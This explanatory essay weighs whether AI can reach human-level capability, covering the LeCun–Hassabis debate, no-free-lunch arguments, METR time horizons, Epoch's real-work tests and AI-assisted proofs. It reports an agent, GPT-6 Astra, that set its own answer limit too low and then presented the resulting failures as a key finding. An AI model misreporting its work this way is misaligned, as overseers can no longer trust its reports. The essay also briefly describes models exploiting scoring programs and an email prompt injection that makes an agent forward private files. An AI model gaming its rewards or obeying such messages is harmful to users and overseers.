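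In a later paper, *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, Guerzhoy (2026) adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If no physical process could do this in a reasonable time, our existence would be almost unbelievably lucky. We can't infer much from this about the time and resources required, because evolution had billions of years and an entire planet. Children are a more direct example, since each learns human-like behaviour from limited experience within about 20 years, though with a brain that evolution has prepared for the task. That preparation is an inductive bias, which the proof leaves out.

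Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have proved that learning will succeed. Nobody knows whether engineers will find the right biases for everything people do, and van Rooij's team are right that being possible in principle does not make human-level AI inevitable.

### How general is the brain?

All these arguments treat human intelligence as a very high standard. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, thinks people overrate it. In December 2025, as he was leaving Meta, he said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that our own generality is "simply an illusion". Language Log's *AMI not AGI?* quotes him calling human intelligence "quite specialized" in an earlier talk. His favourite example is chess, which people play badly compared with computers because they can't hold enough possible moves in memory.

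According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, and said that the brain can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it remarkable that a brain that evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess, let alone aeroplanes.

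Hassabis was appealing to the idea of a Turing machine, an imaginary computer with unlimited memory that can carry out any calculation another computer can. A person with enough paper can do the same by following instructions. But if a Go network needs a billion multiplications to judge one position, a person taking ten seconds over each would need more than 300 years. Following a given method is also different from discovering it, so being able to compute anything does not by itself mean being able to learn anything.

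LeCun and three co-authors argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026) that a brain with limited time, memory and attention can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. "We feel general because we can't perceive our blind spots," they write.

A rough calculation supports them. With 50 yes/no inputs, there are about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible situations, and 2 to the power of 1.1 × 10¹⁵ possible rules that give a yes or no to each. If the brain's 100 trillion synapses stored ten bits each, they could be in only 2 to the power of 10¹⁵ states, so brains could represent only a tiny fraction of the rules. The same limit would apply to any computer with the same amount of memory.

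The dispute also turns on the no-free-lunch theorem, which says that no learning method is better than any other when averaged over all possible problems. Imagine someone on an island where mushrooms are red or brown and large or small. Both kinds of red mushroom have made her ill, and the small brown ones have not. She guesses that large brown ones are safe. But if every assignment of "safe" and "poisonous" to the four kinds is equally likely, half of those that fit her experience make the large brown ones poisonous. Guessing the opposite would work equally well. In general, for yes/no questions and cases that the learner hasn't seen,

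$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{accuracy}(\text{learner}, f) = \frac{1}{2}$$

where *F* is the set of all possible rules *f*. A learner that does better than chance on some rules must do worse on others.

Goldfeder and colleagues conclude that an AI that can do everything isn't feasible, and that a system focused on fewer tasks will usually beat one that spreads its resources widely. Hassabis accepts that any practical system has to specialise to some extent. But *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the theorem may not limit machine learning much in practice, because real problems share a lot of structure.

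The paper measures structure by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a piece of data. A very short program can produce a million alternating zeros and ones. Most strings have no such pattern, and fewer than one in a thousand can be shortened by more than ten bits. The no-free-lunch theorem gives patternless cases the same weight as any others, but the problems people care about are rarely patternless. A learner that prefers simple patterns will therefore do well on a wide range of real problems, and both brains and neural networks seem to prefer them.

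LeCun and Hassabis disagree more about what to compare brains with than about brains themselves. LeCun measures human abilities against everything that is possible, and Hassabis measures them against what people might want to do, given unlimited time. Others use "general" even more loosely. In an article for the University of California, Johnson describes four scholars who think current language models already have general intelligence by reasonable standards. Fortune (2026) reports that Hassabis told an audience at Davos in January 2026 that today's systems were "nowhere near" it.

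The no-free-lunch theorem applies equally to brains and machines, so it gives brains no advantage. If LeCun is right that evolution specialised us for survival, we also have no reason to expect machines to stop at our level in chess, mathematics or anything else our ancestors did not need.

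## What do the differences imply about how capable AI could become?

Nobody has found a principle that would stop machines at the human level, so doubts about how capable they could become rest mostly on their mistakes. But a machine that fails at an easy task can often still do harder ones. KataGo played normal games of Go better than any human during the same years in which it misjudged rings of stones and could lose dozens of stones to a trick an amateur would see through. Judging ability by simple mistakes works fairly well for people, because their abilities usually go together. An accountant who can't add up a short column of figures probably can't audit a bank either.

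### Average and worst-case performance

A program's average performance is how often it succeeds across the situations it usually meets. Its worst-case performance is how often it succeeds in the situation that suits it least. If *r(x)* is its chance of success in situation *x*, and *p(x)* is how often that situation comes up, then

$$\text{average} = \sum_x p(x)\,r(x), \qquad \text{worst case} = \min_x r(x)$$

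Suppose a Go program always loses when a certain pattern appears on the board and wins 99% of its other games. Ordinary opponents produce the pattern by chance in one game in 10,000, so the program wins 98.99% of its games against them. If an opponent learns to produce the pattern in 95% of games, the program's win rate against that opponent is just under 5%, although its weights haven't changed.

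Training on ordinary games does almost nothing to fix a flaw if fixing it would raise the average win rate by only a hundredth of a percentage point. The Go program KataGo had a similar flaw in handling large rings of stones, and an attacker that could steer play towards these rings won 97% of its games.

How much a silly weakness matters therefore depends on whether an opponent chooses the situations the system faces. Translation, weather forecasting and the search for better battery materials resemble ordinary play, because nobody is searching for inputs that make the system fail. Spam filtering, fraud detection and the defence of computer networks resemble games against the attacker, because spammers, fraudsters and hackers keep trying things until something works. An AI agent that reads email from strangers is in the same position. Someone could test hundreds of messages on their own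 copy of the model until one made it forward private files, and then send that message to everyone who uses it.

A system's mistakes can be exploited even without a human opponent. When engineers reward a model for whatever a scoring program accepts, training finds and reinforces outputs that exploit the program's mistakes, which is how the boat in *CoastRunners* ended up circling in a lagoon. Good average performance is also not very reassuring if a single failure is very expensive. If a system fails once in 10,000 uses, a $10 mistake adds a tenth of a cent to the average cost of each use, but a $10 million accident adds $1,000.

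Weaknesses matter much less to a system that attacks. A hacker whose AI fails against 99 networks may be satisfied with the hundredth. Research can work the same way if there is a reliable test of success. Suppose a model finds a correct proof of some theorem in only 1% of its attempts and ruins the rest with silly errors. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 500 is correct is

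$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

This helps only if something can pick out the few good proofs from about 495 bad ones.

### Two famous problems

In mathematics, people can pick out correct proofs with Lean, a programming language for writing proofs so precisely that a computer can check every step. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, concerns where a certain function equals zero, and it limits how unevenly the prime numbers can be spread. For example, about 37.6 billion of the numbers up to a trillion are prime, and the hypothesis implies that a standard estimate of that count is off by at most about 1.1 million.

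The proof is 17 million lines long, probably more Lean code than people had ever written, according to Williams's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026). Nobody is going to read all of it, so confidence in the result comes from the checking. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis, and two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. Dozens of people rebuilt the library and got the same output. Several proof checkers, written by different people in different programming languages, then accepted the proof. Using several checkers matters because a long search might find a false proof that exploits a bug in one, but would be very unlikely to find one that passes them all.

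Alpöge contributed a good deal himself. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that he began with a simpler setting, then steered the search towards one where he might combine two ideas. Claude made a crucial suggestion near the end of the argument.

People seem to have contributed less to the next result, a solution to the invariant subspace problem that Anthropic released on December 2 and credits to an internal Claude model. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument and improved the presentation. The problem is whether every operation of a certain kind, in a space with infinitely many dimensions, must map some smaller part of the space into itself, as spinning a globe keeps the line through its poles in place. Claude built an operation that does not, so the answer is no. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample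 to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) ran the proof through three checkers. It also confirmed that the proof addresses the original problem, not a version for a looser kind of space, for which counterexamples were already known.

Forecasters did not expect this so soon. According to Williams, the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. The hypothesis is one of the Millennium prize problems, and forecasters with strong track records had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of them by the end of the year. Only six months before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI had reported the first case of a language model settling even a somewhat famous problem. A person may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has written a 900-page draft proof, which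 mathematicians are still working through.

### Tasks of 27 hours

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, tries to measure progress on a scale people can understand, using a model's time horizon. This is the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The model may finish much sooner. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) estimates that the best public models have time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers, most of them in software. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour.

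The standard calculation assumes that success falls off smoothly as tasks get longer:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{b}}$$

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *H* is the model's time horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls. If *H* is 27 hours and *b* is 1, the model completes 50% of 27-hour tasks and 80% of tasks that take a person 6¾ hours. It reaches 99% only on tasks that take a person 16 minutes or less. The 16-minute figure is well outside the range where the formula is most reliable, but it illustrates how a model with a very long time horizon can still fail at short jobs fairly often.

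The scale is also uneven, and individual measurements on it are imprecise. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people half an hour were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but beyond half an hour, difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human completion times could move a horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured horizon of 27 hours would be compatible with a true value anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours. The growth rate changed much less, by under 10% in every version of the analysis.

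Kinniment and colleagues estimate that horizons now double about every 3.6 months. If that continued for a year, they would grow about tenfold, from 27 hours to nearly seven working weeks.

### Work without an answer key

Results from inside AI companies look much less impressive. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons estimated from benchmarks with what OpenAI and Google have published about their staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure for the same models and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam's numbers imply that OpenAI's models had a horizon of only about 12 minutes on real work.

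Part of this difference may come from the method. Naam's benchmark horizons were converted from a general index of AI ability, not measured directly. Some of the real requests may also have been impossible for anyone, an objection he discusses. But these problems probably don't account for all of a 33-fold difference, and tests by other groups found a difference in the same direction.

One of these groups is Epoch AI, a research organisation that gave models tasks from its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning experiments. It graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models in the October round met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks involving judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the answer length limit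 so low that 22% of its runs produced no answer. It then reported the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. When asked for a chart in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 crammed in so much information that the chart's point was lost.

A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. The models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. The best result was in analysing a data centre, where two Claude models reached the level of a contractor.

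METR found something similar when it added tasks that depend on judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models designed new AI tests for METR's researchers, who found none of them useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, had a milder experience of the same problem. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (2026), he describes asking Claude Fable 5.2 to recreate a notoriously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941. The model produced a website covering 35 major works, which he thinks would have taken people months, and he found no major errors. But the first version was joyless, the second was a children's game about ringing bells, and the model wrote confident readings of poems without checking what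 Auden had said about them. It corrected each problem within minutes, but only after Mollick pointed it out.

### Why are the results so uneven?

One explanation is that models become good at tasks a computer can score. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a November 2026 essay by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A program can score millions of proofs, but it takes years to find out whether a research question was worth asking.

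Recent progress fits the idea that AI improves faster on tasks whose answers are easy to check. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, mostly in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It had not sped up on another measure, which tested models without external tools, a setup that developers had not made a focus of reinforcement learning. The comparison is weak because there was only about a year of earlier data.

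When a task has no score, a second model could judge the answers, but training would then reward answers that exploit the judge's mistakes. METR's results suggest that models are still worse than people at judging some kinds of argument. The problem may be solvable, but solving it is harder than buying more computing power.

Others think today's systems lack some specific ability. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Yann LeCun argued that language models will never reach human-like intelligence because they have no world model, an internal model of cause and effect that predicts the results of actions (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). He said they succeed "because language is easy", and pointed out that models can pass the bar exam, yet nobody has a domestic robot. His new company is trying to train world models on video.

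Later results count against the strongest version of this claim. GPT-6 Astra wrote its own rules for unfamiliar games in ARC-AGI-3 and used them to plan its moves, so a language model can predict consequences at least in small, orderly worlds. LeCun's point about robots is much harder to answer with results from puzzles and proofs, because the physical world is large and disorderly.

Hassabis was less categorical. He gave a 50% chance of human-level AI within the decade and thought it might take one or two more breakthroughs. He said AI still needed to learn from a few examples, learn continuously, have long-term memory, and reason and plan better. Reasoning and planning have clearly improved since then, but continual learning is still a research problem. He also said that thinking up an important conjecture is much harder than proving one. The Riemann proof doesn't contradict this, because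 Riemann supplied the conjecture.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects the remaining gaps to close soon. At Davos he predicted that AI would replace the work of all software developers within a year and do Nobel-level research in several fields within two years. The first deadline has almost passed, and that forecast looks much too bold, since the models used inside OpenAI reliably complete only short tasks. The research forecast looks more plausible after this autumn, at least for mathematics.

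Some gaps have closed quickly. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of runs at the basic difficulty. Epoch also dropped a simple charting task from its October test because Claude Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that work.

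Epoch's November scores are harder to interpret. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from its predecessor's 65% in October. GPT-6.2 Astra, which roughly ties with Claude Fable 5.2 on Epoch's general index of ability, scored 65%, the same as GPT-6 Astra. If the two rounds are comparable, progress on benchmarks brought better work from Claude Fable but not from GPT Astra. Differences in what each company trains its models to do could produce this result, but steady progress on everything at once would not.

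Dependence on checkable feedback best explains the present pattern because it predicts which tasks will lag. It also overlaps with the idea that models are missing an ingredient. One missing ingredient might be the broad value function that Sutskever thinks emotions provide, since a model that could evaluate its own progress would need fewer outside checks. None of this sets a permanent limit, and the feedback explanation would fail if models caught up on open-ended work without any better way of judging it.

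### Does AI need to learn as people do?

Slow learning is less of a handicap for something that engineers can copy. Suppose a person needs 10 years of practice to master a job and a machine needs the equivalent of 1,000. If *N* workers are needed, the average practice per worker is

$$\text{people: } 10 \text{ years}, \qquad \text{machine: } \frac{1{,}000}{N} \text{ years}$$

If a machine needs 100 times as much practice as a person to learn a job, then spreading that practice over 100 copies makes the amount per worker equal to a person's, and with 1,000 copies it is only a tenth as much. Machines can also practice very fast. In 19 days, KataGo played as many games of Go as a person would in 2,300 years. And one person can direct many copies at once. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes the company's researchers doing this with coding agents throughout the day.

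So a machine can outperform people at a job without learning like a person, if it can practise quickly and often and its mistakes are easy to detect. Go, programming and formal mathematics meet these conditions, but many jobs don't. A trial that follows patients for five years takes five years, however many copies of a model are running. Nobody can practise a million times for a new disease, or for the first week at a company whose customs aren't written down. People manage these situations because they learn from a few events and use what they learned later. A model with frozen weights can keep notes, but it has to work out what to write down. For example, the agent that mistook its own low limit for a discovery would have written down the wrong lesson.

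Copying a model also copies its flaws, which matters even when no one is trying to exploit them. A thousand accountants can catch one another's mistakes because they make different ones, but a thousand copies of one model may all miss the same error.

An AI can also prove a result without helping mathematicians understand it. Tao, whom Williams quotes, said in March that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because solving them should require new mathematics or a new link between distant fields. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages, which Alpöge called an "unreadable travesty of slop". Mathematicians now know that the hypothesis is true but not yet why. Not every AI proof has this problem, though; the paper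 on invariant subspaces is five pages long.

AI may also help find a better way for machines to learn. OpenAI announced in September that it had an automated "research intern" for well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher up to a few days. It aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028. Research on learning methods suits automation in one respect, because a program can measure how much practice a new network needs to reach a given score. A method that AI discovers this way could give later systems the quick, lasting learning that present ones lack. People at OpenAI still set the research priorities and judge which ideas are worth pursuing.
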